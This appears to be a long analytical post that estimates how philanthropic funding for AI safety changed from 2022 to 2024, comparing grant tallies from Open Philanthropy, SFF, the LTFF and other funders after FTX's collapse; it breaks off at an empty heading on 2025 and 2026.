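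The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says that the forum still had money left to give. The fund therefore adds nothing to grants paid in 2023 and probably less than $5 million to those paid in 2024. Its total could overlap with SFF's, because Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, also backs the fund. It doesn't overlap with McAleese's $32 million, which covers only the companies' own teams.

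On 14 December 2023, OpenAI announced *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, non-profits and individual researchers, and promised answers within four weeks of the closing date. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it for compute and research costs. Because the announcement came so late in the year, the money almost certainly counts towards 2024 or later.

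## The fall in funding from November 2022 to the end of 2023

By McAleese's figures, the main funders' AI safety grants fell from about $117 million in 2022 to $80 million in 2023. The obvious cause is FTX's bankruptcy, since its Future Fund accounts for $32 million of the 2022 total. But people who complained of a contraction in 2023 could mean that funders gave less than in 2022, that they gave less than the field had expected, or that more applicants were competing for each dollar. The evidence for the first claim is weaker than these figures suggest, and the other two have better support.

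### FTX's bankruptcy and its grantees

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Some people it had promised money were never paid. Others had received their money but were afraid to spend it, because the bankruptcy estate might demand it back. A commenter on John Wentworth's 2023 forum post *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* describes both problems and adds that other funders made up only part of the loss.

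A tally of grants does not show the second problem. Suppose a small research group received $500,000 from the Future Fund in May 2022 and had $300,000 left in November. The tally counts the whole $500,000 in 2022. If the group sets the $300,000 aside in case of a claim, it has to raise another $300,000 to do the work it had planned for 2023, although it appears well funded.

Replacement grants can inflate a tally. In the comments on a 2024 Open Philanthropy progress report, a researcher describes losing an FTX grant meant to cover some salary. Another funder gave a smaller amount, and Open Philanthropy then paid the difference between that and the sum it had approved. If FTX had announced the original grant before August 2022, McAleese's method would count both the grant and its replacements, though the researcher was paid only once.

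FTX's collapse also took up other funders' time. Ajeya Cotra began making technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy in November 2022 and spent her first few months working full-time on applicants who had lost FTX funding, most of them academics with their own research groups. Some of Open Philanthropy's grants from that period therefore sustained existing projects rather than funding new ones.

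In July 2022, the leaders of FTX's Future Fund reported another $25 million of grants in the pipeline, on top of the $132 million they had already announced for all causes. If AI safety's share stayed at 15 per cent, about $4 million of the $25 million was due to go to the field.

### Open Philanthropy's higher bar

The money behind the field had started to shrink before FTX failed. A commenter on Wentworth's post recalled a 2021 estimate by 80,000 Hours that the capital committed to effective altruism had grown by about 37 per cent a year since 2015, while the number of engaged people had grown by 14 per cent. 80,000 Hours called this a funding overhang, meaning more money than the available people could use. In August 2022 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours reported that falls in share and cryptocurrency prices had halved the committed capital. At the earlier growth rates, that would undo almost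 four years of growth in capital per person.

Open Philanthropy's available assets also fell. It reported that they dropped by half and then recovered half of the loss, which would leave them at about three-quarters of their peak. In 2022 it raised its cost-effectiveness bar, the minimum good it must expect per dollar to make a grant, and after an internal review it decided to keep the higher bar. It also wrote that the end of the Future Fund had left a "sizable funding gap" in AI safety and pandemic prevention.

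Open Philanthropy's total giving was rising while its recorded AI safety grants fell by 37 per cent. It planned to give $700 million in 2023, up from $650 million in 2022, and later put its annual giving at over $750 million. The higher bar for grants might explain the difference, as might a lack of staff or grants missing from the database, but a general shortage of cash can't.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's gap

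The LTFF had smaller reserves and also raised its bar for grants. According to EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023), a report on the fund's grants, the new bar would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier in 2022, assuming its managers' numerical ratings were consistent over time. Even with the higher bar, the fund spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023. On 3 July it had $992,870 left, about one month's spending, and it hoped to raise at least $10 million for the coming year.

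The LTFF was also becoming more independent of Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45 per cent of its money in 2022. For six months, Open Philanthropy would replace its direct giving with $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million. This is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had less to give. If the LTFF's income in 2022 roughly matched its $10 million in grants, Open Philanthropy gave it about $4.5 million that year. The new offer was worth up to $3.5 million in six months, though the amount now depended on other people's donations.

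On 13 September, Linchuan Zhang, a manager of the fund who posts as Linch (2023), reported that donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million. The match brought the total to $3.3 million, or $550,000 a month over six months. Linch thought $1 million a month was a good target, which left a gap of $450,000 a month.

The size of the gap depends on what Zhang counted. He left out likely donations that had not yet arrived. He described the fund as "no longer very funding constrained" for the next six months, although it could still use more money. Donors had claimed only $2.2 million of the match. Another $650,000 in donations would have brought in the remaining $1.3 million, giving the fund $5.25 million for the six months, or $875,000 a month.

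The target was higher than the fund's spending in the previous year, when it made about 250 grants worth $10 million, or roughly $830,000 a month. The $550,000 was 45 per cent below the target but only a third below the previous year's monthly average.

The LTFF seems to have cut back. Its recorded grants for 2023 totaled $6.67 million. If $3 million of that went out from March to May, it granted an average of about $410,000 a month in the other nine months, though the database may have been missing some of the later grants.

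A shortfall of $450,000 a month for six months comes to $2.7 million. If two-thirds of that would have gone to AI safety, the field lost $1.8 million, less than 2 per cent of what the main funders gave in 2022. But the LTFF's average AI safety grant in 2022 was $38,000, so $1.8 million would have paid for about 47 grants.

### Fewer dollars than in 2022

In July 2023 McAleese forecast that the main funders would give AI safety about 30 per cent less that year than in 2022. He expected Open Philanthropy to give $50 million. A few months later, Ville and Jona thought that figure was too low. They counted about $36 million in Open Philanthropy grants from January to July and projected closer to $60 million for the year. They still expected the main funders' total to fall.

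The recorded figures were close to McAleese's forecast. The January 2024 version of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives $46 million for Open Philanthropy, and the total of $80 million is 32 per cent below 2022's.

But if Ville and Jona's count was right, only $10 million of the $46 million is left for August to December. Open Philanthropy's grants would have fallen from about $5.1 million a month to $2 million, and $2.6 million of the $10 million was a single grant to EleutherAI in November. Either Open Philanthropy sharply slowed its AI grantmaking or it had not yet posted many of the later grants when McAleese updated his figures on 2 January.

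Late posting seems the more likely explanation, because it had already happened that year. The July 2023 version of McAleese's overview seems to have included about $17 million of Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants. A few months later, Ville and Jona found more than twice as much for January to July. They may have classified some grants differently, but probably not half of them. McAleese's January 2025 revision repeats the $46 million, so he may never have added the late grants. A new count of grants dated August to December 2023 would show which explanation is right.

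SFF's giving, by contrast, increased. Ville and Jona reported that it gave about $18 million to all causes in 2022 and $21 million in the first half of 2023, and that it expected to give another $9–21 million in the second half. Its 2023 total would then be $30–42 million, at least about two-thirds more than in 2022.

McAleese's figures for SFF's AI safety grants rise much faster, from $7 million to $30 million. SFF may have moved money towards AI, but McAleese also seems to have changed what he counted. His total for SFF since 2019 rose by $23 million between the July and January versions, and new grants from 2023 account for only $17 million of that. The other $6 million must belong to earlier years. If all of it was from 2022, SFF gave $13 million to AI safety that year instead of $7 million, and the field's total fell slightly more than it appears to have.

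The table shows how much the result depends on these choices. In the Epoch AI row, Open Philanthropy's $6.9 million grant is dated December 2022 instead of April 2023.

| Assumption | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded figures | $117m | $80m | −32% |
| FTX never paid a quarter of its counted grants | $109m | $80m | −27% |
| No FTX money in 2022 | $85m | $80m | −6% |
| Open Philanthropy gave $60m in 2023 | $117m | $94m | −20% |
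| Both of the previous two | $85m | $94m | +11% |
| SFF gave $6m more in 2022 | $123m | $80m | −35% |
| Epoch AI grant made four months earlier | $124m | $73m | −41% |

It is very unlikely that FTX paid none of its grants, so the third row is more useful as a comparison of the three surviving funders. Their combined giving hardly changed, so nearly all of the net fall comes from the Future Fund's closure.

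Some new funders are missing from the 2023 figures. Ville and Jona list five new grantmaking programmes that year, four of which had together committed $8.5–9.7 million. Of this, $5 million came from Lightspeed Grants, which is already in McAleese's SFF total. Another of the four supports charity infrastructure across all causes. That leaves about $3 million from the regranting platform Manifund and the Foresight Institute. Even if all of it was new money for AI safety, the recorded fall would still be 29 per cent.

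Funding seems most likely to have fallen by between a fifth and a third. The lower end assumes that FTX paid most of its grants and that Open Philanthropy's true total was near $60 million.

### Fewer dollars than expected

The shortfall against expectations was probably larger. Ville and Jona wrote that the collapse had cost effective altruism several hundred million dollars a year compared with what people had expected a year earlier. They gave no separate figure for AI safety, but the Future Fund's plans allow a rough estimate.

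If the fund had spent at its planned rate of $100 million a year and given 15 per cent to AI safety, the field would have received $15 million in 2023. Extrapolating from the $32 million that McAleese counted for about half of 2022 gives $64 million instead.

If the other three funders had repeated their $85 million from 2022, the field could have expected between $100 million and $149 million in 2023. The recorded $80 million is 20 to 46 per cent less. Even if Open Philanthropy gave $60 million, the total would be $94 million, which is still below that range, so this shortfall doesn't depend on the missing grants. It also doesn't depend on whether FTX paid what it owed for 2022, because people had planned on the assumption that more would follow.

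The choice of starting date matters. Someone who read Todd's update in August 2022 already had reason to expect less money, three months before the bankruptcy, while someone who had just received a Future Fund grant that summer probably expected more. The commenter who described the stranded grantees thought that the prospect of FTX money had encouraged people to start projects and enter the field, and that they were still looking for funding after the money was gone.

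### More applicants for each dollar

Lightspeed Grants offered $5 million in its first round in 2023 and received about 600 applications. An applicant who posted the rejection email reported that the default requests totalled about $150 million and the maximum requests about $350 million. Lightspeed's budget could cover about 3 per cent of the default requests, which averaged about $250,000. Together, the default requests exceeded the main funders' total giving to AI safety in 2022, though Lightspeed also accepted proposals on other long-term risks.

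The Nonlinear Network, which let people apply to several funders at once, received about 500 applications in its first round. Its organizers wrote in the comments on Wentworth's post that most of these applicants had not applied to other effective altruist funders such as the LTFF.

Neither round can show that competition had increased, because neither had an earlier round to compare it with. A low success rate doesn't prove that money was scarce either, since the Future Fund accepted only about 4 per cent of applications when it had more money than it could easily give away. Ville and Jona also pointed out that nobody outside these funds knew how many of the rejected proposals were good enough to fund. Adding up requests to several funders could also count the same project more than once.

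The LTFF provides better evidence because it operated in both years. It spent about $830,000 a month in 2022. Its new, higher bar would have ruled out 28 per cent of that year's grants. If those grants were of average size, about $600,000 a month went to projects that would still have passed. In the spring of 2023 the fund spent $1 million a month on projects above that bar, two-thirds more. The comparison is rough, since the 2023 figure covers only three months and the fund may have used the higher bar for part of 2022. But it suggests that the number of good proposals was growing, as well as the number of applicants.

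People had several reasons to apply for funding in 2023. One commenter left Waymo, the self-driving car company, after a hiring freeze and layoffs, and went into interpretability research. Another left Amazon after layoffs there, and said the release of GPT-4 in March had made AI safety seem more urgent. Others had started with FTX money and needed a new funder.

The change in funding per researcher is harder to estimate. A commenter compared two years of roughly flat funding with growth of about 30 per cent a year in the number of researchers, and concluded that the funding overhang could be gone. If funding were flat and the number of researchers grew by 28 per cent, funding per researcher would fall by 22 per cent. With the recorded 32 per cent fall in funding, it would fall by 47 per cent. The growth rate probably comes from McAleese's rough 2022 model, so neither result deserves much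 confidence. Still, the flat-funding calculation shows how much competition for money could increase without a large fall in total funding.

### Whether money or staff was the limit

Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in July 2023 that the field had changed within the previous month or two. For years, he wrote, alignment grantmakers had told him that they lacked good projects and had money left over. Now they had more promising projects than they could fund. He gave Lightspeed and the LTFF as examples.

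Wentworth's evidence for a funding shortage was mostly word of mouth. He wasn't a grantmaker, an LTFF grant funded his own work, and he didn't know whether the shortage would last. But others reported similar experiences. A commenter from FAR AI, a research non-profit, wrote that it could definitely use more funding and that organizations should set tighter budgets, since spending that made sense a year or two earlier might no longer be justified. Another commenter thought the field had been short of money since FTX collapsed, which would mean the shortage began six or seven months earlier than Wentworth thought.

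Several commenters disagreed about what limited Open Philanthropy's AI safety grantmaking. One said its staff had told them at a conference that the problem was a shortage of qualified people to assess grants. Another replied that Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for grants because less money was available, and that funders do this when money is the limit.

In September, Cotra responded to general talk of tight funding by writing that AI safety was a top priority for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to spend more on it, but that all three of its teams working on AI were badly understaffed. She was the only person there whose main job was funding technical research. Apart from the FTX cases, renewals of existing grants and referrals from advisers had taken up much of her time. She had chosen not to invite open applications because she couldn't have kept up with them.

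Cotra explained that Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's PhD or career change. New groups with inexperienced founders had often run into complications, and senior staff hadn't had time to work out a policy on them. A founder could therefore fail to get a grant even though Open Philanthropy had the money and liked the research.

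Open Philanthropy's job advertisements support her account. On 29 September it advertised more than 20 jobs in its work on global catastrophic risks. Two weeks later, Cotra's *New roles on my team* (2023) added three more in technical AI safety. A funder that expected to make fewer grants would have little reason to hire so many grantmaking staff. The advertisement for the AI policy team described a programme that aimed to give away more than $100 million a year, over twice Open Philanthropy's recorded AI total for 2023.

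The two accounts mostly concern different funders. The LTFF could assess more good proposals than it could fund. According to another commenter, it made 135 AI safety grants in 2022 and Open Philanthropy made 53, although Open Philanthropy spent about 14 times as much. Open Philanthropy had the money but too few people to assess proposals, especially from applicants it didn't already know. An applicant could go unfunded for either reason.

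The argument about the bar is harder to dismiss, because whether a funder is short of money depends on where it sets its bar. A fund with $10 million to spend and $14 million of acceptable proposals is short of money. If it raises its bar until only $10 million of proposals pass, it no longer is, though its budget and applicants are the same. Open Philanthropy could therefore be right that a lack of staff limited its grantmaking in 2023, and still have rejected projects it would have funded when its assets were at their peak.

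A shortage of staff can also stop new money from increasing total funding. An applicant to Open Philanthropy in early 2023 received $200,000 through SFF while the application was pending. When Open Philanthropy approved its own grant, it reduced the amount by exactly $200,000. It could have given that money to another project, but if it had no staff to assess one, SFF's money would have added nothing to the field's funding that year.

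This is one case, from an anonymous source whose story first appeared in garbled form. Someone at Open Philanthropy replied that it is generally not good to cancel out another funder's money completely after agreeing to fund a project. But if funders' money was often cancelled out this way, part of the $27 million drop at Open Philanthropy could have resulted from the $23 million rise at SFF.

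## Whether funding recovered in 2024

McAleese's total for AI safety funding in 2024 is $111.2 million, nearly 40 per cent more than his $80 million for 2023. Almost all of the increase comes from sources he left out of the 2023 total. The three funders he counted in both years together gave about $80 million each year. A narrower count from October 2024 seemed to show that Open Philanthropy's technical grants, excluding evaluations, had fallen by more than 80 per cent in two years, but much of that fall disappeared once Open Philanthropy reported its full-year figures.

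### McAleese's total for 2024

McAleese worked out the 2024 figures in January 2025, posted them in a comment on his overview, and added them to its spreadsheet and chart. The table shows them beside his 2023 figures.

| Source | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46m | $63.6m |
| SFF | $30m | $13.2m |
| LTFF | $4.3m | $4m |
| Three funders together | $80.3m | $80.8m |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | not in total | $10m |
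| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants | not in total | $9.9m |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | not in total | $5m |
| AI Safety Fund | not in total | $3m |
| Manifund | not in total | $1.5m |
| Other | not in total | $1m |
| Total | $80.3m | $111.2m |

Open Philanthropy gave $17.6 million more than in 2023 and SFF gave $16.8 million less, so these changes almost cancelled out. SFF's 2023 figure included the $5 million Lightspeed round, but its giving fell by nearly half even excluding that round. SFF's grants to all causes came to $19.86 million in 2024, and McAleese classed about two-thirds of that as AI safety.

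The LTFF had planned to spend $8.4 million on all causes in 2024, but it granted only $5.4 million. McAleese assigned about three-quarters of this to AI safety, raising the share for the second year in a row. His estimate of the fund's AI safety giving therefore fell by only a fifth from 2022 to 2024, while its total giving fell by 46 per cent. The share that went to AI safety may really have risen, but his AI figures understate how fast the fund as a whole was shrinking.

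The other six rows add $30.4 million, and most of those sources were already active in 2023. In his notes on universities, McAleese had estimated NSF's safety programme at $10 million for 2023 as well. Adding it to both years gives $90.3 million for 2023 and $90.8 million for 2024. Both totals count Open Philanthropy's share of the NSF money twice. FLI and Manifund also made grants in 2023. FLI had not yet published a summary of its 2024 grants, so McAleese estimated its $5 million from the programmes it announced that year and was unsure of the figure.

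The two industry programmes are the only large entries that were new in 2024. Together they gave $12.9 million, and including them raises the 2024 total to $103.7 million, about 15 per cent more than in 2023. This is the best case for a recovery in McAleese's figures. It depends mostly on OpenAI's $10 million programme, which had awarded nearly all its money by the end of the year.

All of these totals are below the 2022 level. McAleese's 2022 figure of $117 million covers only four funders, yet it is higher than his 2024 figure for nine sources. Without the FTX Future Fund, the 2022 figure is $85 million, so the other funders gave roughly the same amount in all three years.

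Late posting of grants makes this comparison less certain, though it may matter less than it did for the fall in 2023. McAleese counted each year's grants the following January, so both totals probably omit some of Open Philanthropy's later awards. If a fifth of Open Philanthropy's grant money was missing in both years, the three funders gave about $92 million in 2023 and $97 million in 2024, a rise of 5 per cent. If Open Philanthropy gave $60 million in 2023, as Ville and Jona projected, and the 2024 data were complete, the three funders' total fell by 14 per cent.

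### Barnes's count of technical grants

In October 2024 Tom Barnes spent a few hours going through Open Philanthropy's grant database to see what kinds of research the money paid for, and published the results as *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. He took the grants labeled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", set aside those for policy, treated the rest as technical AI safety, and sorted them by subject.

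Barnes usually judged a grant by its name alone, only occasionally looking further, and warned that there were definitely errors. A title such as "General Support" gives little idea of what an organization does, and one grant can pay for several kinds of work.

He found $28 million in technical grants for 2024 so far. About 68 per cent of this, or $19 million, was for evaluations and benchmarks, mostly from one call for proposals on testing AI agents built on language models. The remaining $9 million covered areas including interpretability, robustness, forecasting and training for new researchers.

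Barnes projected that the $9 million would reach $10.8 million by the end of the year, which is about what scaling ten months up to twelve gives. The last row of the table uses figures that Open Philanthropy published later.

| Year | Technical grants without evaluations | Change from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1m | |
| 2023 | $43.4m | −30% |
| 2024, Barnes's projection | $10.8m | −83% |
| 2024, from Open Philanthropy's later figures | about $25m | −60% |

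Barnes's figure for 2022 is high partly because he used a broad definition of technical work. Open Philanthropy granted $72 million under the AI label that year, and about $27 million of that went to non-technical work, but he can't have excluded more than about $10 million as policy or evaluations. He probably counted the $13.3 million grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Without it, his 2022 figure would be just under $49 million and the projected fall would be 78 per cent.

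Barnes's 2023 figure suggests that McAleese's January 2024 count was probably too low because Open Philanthropy had not yet posted all of its 2023 grants. McAleese found $46 million under the AI label for 2023, including policy. Barnes, counting nine months later, found $43.4 million without policy or evaluations. Both can be right only if Open Philanthropy gave less than $3 million to policy and evaluations combined, which seems very unlikely for a funder with a whole team working on AI policy.

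### Why $28 million became $50 million

Barnes's $28 million and McAleese's $63.6 million come from the same database under the same label. McAleese included policy grants and counted in January, when Open Philanthropy had posted more of the year's awards.

Someone at Open Philanthropy replied to Barnes that two months of the year remained and some approved grants were not yet on the website, so the $28 million was a "modest underestimate" and not directly comparable with earlier years. But Open Philanthropy later wrote in its review of the year that it had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety in 2024, almost 80 per cent more than Barnes had found. Scaling his $28 million to a full year gives only about $34 million.

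Open Philanthropy also reported spending roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents. That leaves about $25 million for other technical work, more than twice Barnes's projection. The comparison isn't exact, because Open Philanthropy's technical team may not have counted some of the forecasting and training grants that Barnes included. Still, Barnes was right that funding for technical work other than evaluations had fallen far since 2022. Technical grants including evaluations were at least a fifth lower than in 2022 and may have been slightly higher than in 2023.

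If all $50 million carried the AI label, only about $14 million of McAleese's $63.6 million would be left for policy and everything else. That looks low for a policy programme that had said it aimed to give away more than $100 million a year, so McAleese's 2024 figure may also be too low.

Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy paid for much of the training of technical researchers from a separate budget for building up the field of global catastrophic risks. Barnes's filter excluded those grants, and McAleese's probably did too. Open Philanthropy says that MATS, one of the programmes it funds, was training more than 100 aspiring safety researchers a year.

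### Whether evaluations should count

Barnes separated "direct" research, which aims to make systems safer now, from "investment", which may help later. He put interpretability, robustness and theory in the first group, and training, forecasting and evaluations in the second. He objected to the emphasis on evaluations because they might show exactly when dangerous systems appear without preventing anyone from building them. He also doubted that anyone would act on the results.

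The Open Philanthropy employee accepted that evaluations don't create new ways to make AI safer. But safeguards take money and effort, and a company or government may be more willing to pay for them after seeing what a model can do and how fast it is improving. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how companies and governments respond to evidence. Open Philanthropy later reported that the US and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks to measure whether AI could help carry out cyberattacks or create pandemics. This shows there was demand for the tests, but not whether a bad result would stop a release.

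Others worried that benchmarks could do harm. defun (2024), in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, objected that at least two grants from the same call had gone to professors who were developing AI agents. Princeton University received one of them, $1,045,620 to build a benchmark for software engineering agents. Developers can use a good benchmark to improve the skill it tests, so the money might speed up AI progress. The two grants total about $1.5 million, or 6 per cent of the $25 million, so removing them would hardly change any total. The objection would matter much more if it applied to most of the benchmarks.

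It makes sense to include evaluations in a tally of funding because they fit the usual definition of technical AI safety and the organizations that run them appear in the headcounts. A tally that left them out would also have to leave out those organizations' staff when estimating funding per researcher. Barnes's series is more useful as evidence of which research Open Philanthropy was paying for. Someone looking for a grant in interpretability or alignment theory had good reason to think funding was falling in 2024, even though the total was about the same.

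### Why Open Philanthropy did not spend more

Ajeya Cotra said in 2023 that a staff shortage limited Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. Her colleague Peter Favaloro gave a similar explanation for the technical grants, in reply to a forum writer who complained that the funder had "perhaps 1 full-time grantmaker" for such work. Favaloro agreed that having too few grantmakers had limited its technical grantmaking for a year or two, partly because people with the right technical knowledge were hard to hire. He was setting up a new team and had hired several junior grantmakers.

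Favaloro added that when Open Philanthropy looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. This seems to conflict with the many applicants who couldn't get money in 2023, but he was looking for excellent projects that needed little further development, and early grants often pay for that development. Another commenter in the same discussion wrote that hundreds of people were going through AI safety training programmes with little funding for work afterwards. These people may have good ideas but no project ready for a large grant.

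In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy called its rate of technical spending "too slow" and said it was now trying to catch up. It had looked for a senior outside hire with long experience in technical safety but did not find one. Favaloro took over the programme late in the year, after Cotra chose to focus on tracking AI capabilities.

The review also attributes the low spending partly to Open Philanthropy's disappointment with the results of its earlier technical grants, a reason Cotra and Favaloro had not given. Open Philanthropy later decided that it had been slow to see how much more researchers could learn now that AI systems were more capable. Some of the low spending was therefore deliberate, based on what Open Philanthropy thought the research was worth, and having more grantmakers might not have been enough to change it.

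Either way, the obstacle was not a lack of money at Open Philanthropy. In early 2025 it opened a call for technical proposals and aimed to allocate at least $40 million over a few months, compared with $50 million in all of 2024.

### Money from other donors

Open Philanthropy mostly recommends grants, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, pays for them. The tallies treat the two as one funder, which worked for years. It worked less well by 2024, because Open Philanthropy was also advising other donors, whose grants its database generally left out. Open Philanthropy wrote that the database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of its work, and that it was considering dropping the database.

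In a forum comment in late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, tried to correct several misunderstandings. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down most of the opportunities it saw, often because another funder would suit them better, so a rejection was weak evidence of a project's quality. It also advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks. Over the previous year, this advice had helped move tens of millions of dollars to organizations in the area, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

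One critic replied that he thought Good Ventures still supplied about 95 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, and that the other donors turned down most of its recommendations. Muehlhauser said the 95 per cent figure was wrong, especially for his own team. Open Philanthropy's review later put other donors' share at about 15 per cent of the funds it raised or directed in 2024, across all causes.

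The 15 per cent gives a rough limit on how much AI safety money the database could have missed. The critic put Good Ventures' giving at about $600 million a year. If that was 85 per cent of the total, other donors gave about $106 million. But Open Philanthropy had raised $104 million for a four-year fund to reduce lead poisoning, and the critic guessed that about 80 per cent of it came from other donors. If the 15 per cent includes that whole fund, only about $23 million is left for all other causes. If it includes just one year of the fund, about $85 million is left.

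The lower figure roughly fits Muehlhauser's "tens of millions". Adding all of it to the three funders' 2024 total would give about $104 million, but some of it would have gone to reducing pandemic risk. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers had also advised other donors informally for years, so the 2023 total leaves out some donations made on their advice too.

Muehlhauser and the critic also disagreed about policy groups that work with the political right. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not see itself as the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He denied that this left good groups without money, saying that other donors had millions, perhaps tens of millions, for such work and that his team had found few promising groups. The critic thought the team didn't meet most of the people who could do it. The number of applications can't settle the disagreement, because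 it leaves out any group that expected a rejection and so never applied.

### Todd's case that good projects lacked money

In December 2024 Benjamin Todd, who had reported on effective altruism's finances for 80,000 Hours, argued that AI safety had grown rapidly since the release of ChatGPT and that funding had not kept up. He had just helped recommend grants in an SFF round. SFF had planned to give $5–15 million in that round and gave over $19 million, nearly all of its total for the year. Todd still thought many good projects had received too little.

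His main argument was that some AI safety work could not get money from Good Ventures. By his account, Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety and had recently stopped funding several kinds of work. Other groups couldn't or wouldn't take its money. For example, many think tanks outside the United States did not want to seem influenced by an American organization, and foundations can't pay for political campaigns. Open Philanthropy had also judged that most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how ideal agents reason and act, did not meet its standard for funding.

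Todd guessed that such organizations could approach only donors who held about 25 per cent of the available money, and that in the SFF round they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others. McAleese's table, published the following month, fits the first guess fairly well. Open Philanthropy's $63.6 million is 79 per cent of what the three main funders gave, leaving 21 per cent for organizations it would not support. Open Philanthropy's share of the table's full total is only 57 per cent, but much of the rest came from specialized programmes that would not have funded a think tank or a campaign.

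Todd named several organizations that could use more funding. SFF gave $250,000 to SecureBio, which works on biological risks and AI, and Todd would have been happy to see it get $1 million. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had a major shortfall. The Center for AI Safety and its political arm received $2.7 million from SFF and could have spent more, but got nothing from Open Philanthropy. SFF also published a list of what it would have funded with another $5 million or $10 million, though Todd warned that the list was less reliable than the grants because the recommenders put less effort into it.

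Todd's evidence comes mainly from one round in which he helped choose the grants, and someone who has spent weeks reading proposals may well want to fund more of them. But SFF's decision to exceed its upper target by $4 million suggests that others involved also saw more good projects than they had planned for. His account is also compatible with Favaloro's, because Open Philanthropy could have had trouble finding excellent technical projects while think tanks and other groups outside its reach competed for the remaining fifth of the money.

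The drop in SFF's giving makes this more likely. SFF was the main alternative to Good Ventures, and its AI safety grants fell from $30 million to $13.2 million in 2024 by McAleese's figures. Open Philanthropy's increase kept the total steady, but it could not help organizations that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund. Todd expected new donors such as the Navigation Fund, set up by the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, to fill the most serious gaps within a couple of years. One reader of his post decided to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than planned to give sooner.

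### Later revisions

In November 2025, Jacco Rubens published an update of Tyler Maule's *Historical EA funding data*. He combined the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, SFF and EA Funds (the parent of the LTFF) with yearly totals from Animal Charity Evaluators. He removed duplicates and converted the amounts to 2025 dollars. At first he concluded that effective altruist grantmaking had been falling steadily since 2022.

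One commenter checked and found that between 2022 and 2024, grants for long-term risks fell by 13 per cent and grants for global health by 9 per cent, although the fall in global health was larger in dollars. This contradicted another commenter's view that global health explained the whole decline and that other causes were stable or growing.

If the commenter used Rubens's inflation-adjusted figures, the 13 per cent fall in grants for long-term risks was about 7 per cent in ordinary dollars, because American consumer prices rose by about 7 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Grants from McAleese's three continuing funders fell by 5 per cent over the same two years. Rubens's series also seems to include only funders that survived, since he doesn't list the FTX Future Fund among his sources.

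Rubens's category includes pandemic prevention as well as AI. When a reader asked for a breakdown, he made a quick one using only Open Philanthropy's grants. He found that funding for AI had increased, while funding for other areas was about the same as in the previous five years. A reader who knew the wider field was surprised, because several well-known groups working on other catastrophic risks had shrunk or closed.

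Rubens then withdrew his conclusion about the overall decline. Readers had pointed him to money missing from the databases, including grants that Open Philanthropy had not yet published or would never publish. He raised Open Philanthropy's figures for 2024 and 2025 and added two other sources, Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge. With these changes, total giving no longer seemed to be falling. But he warned that the new figures were much less comparable with those from before 2024, since he had not made the same additions for those years. McAleese's 2024 total has the same problem.

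The best comparison that includes the smaller funders comes from a survey of effective giving organizations. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025) estimates that these organizations moved about $1.1 billion to all causes in 2023 and $1.2 billion in 2024. Excluding Open Philanthropy, the total grew by about 20 per cent, to $500 million. Excluding GiveWell as well, it grew by about 50 per cent, to $300 million. Those percentages imply that the smaller funders moved about $100 million more in 2024 than in 2023, which accounts for the whole increase.

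Founders Pledge grew from $25 million in 2022 to $140 million in 2024, but its members also support climate and global health charities, so only part of that growth can have reached AI safety. Longview is a more serious omission from McAleese's table. It directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024, so its 2024 figure was probably around $30 million or less. Some of that may already be in the table under Open Philanthropy.

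Lucas Moore's *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) gives a rough breakdown by cause, in which about 20 per cent of the money went to all global catastrophic risks in 2024. Twenty per cent of the $1.2 billion is $240 million, more than twice McAleese's total for AI safety. Some of the difference is funding for work on pandemics and nuclear war, and grants for training and community building. The underlying spreadsheet is private, so outsiders can't work out how much of the $240 million went to AI.

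Newer databases make these checks easier but can't include unpublished grants. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster 2026) combines the published data of the major effective altruist funders on one website, which a script can update in seconds. Readers soon noticed that the smallest entries came from errors in reading the data, and that sorting Coefficient Giving's grants by date hid everything after September. Foerster fixed both. Rubens was glad that someone had compiled the data properly and linked to the site from his own post.

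In August 2026, Manifund announced Trace, a database that also estimates what unreported funders gave. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, in more than 4,500 grants. It also includes many grants for animal welfare and other causes, and Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and may have got some wrong. A yearly total from Trace would need the same checks as Barnes's list of grant titles.

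*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 study of how research directions developed, finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, the European Union and others set up institutes and programmes. If so, the field's total funding may have grown even while giving by the main philanthropic funders stayed flat. However, government announcements often cover several years of spending, as Britain's £100 million did. The study also counts only about $1 million in interpretability grants, though Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI $2.6 million for interpretability in a single award. If the data are missing many philanthropic grants, government funding would seem to overtake philanthropy earlier than it really did.

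### The increase in 2025 and 2026

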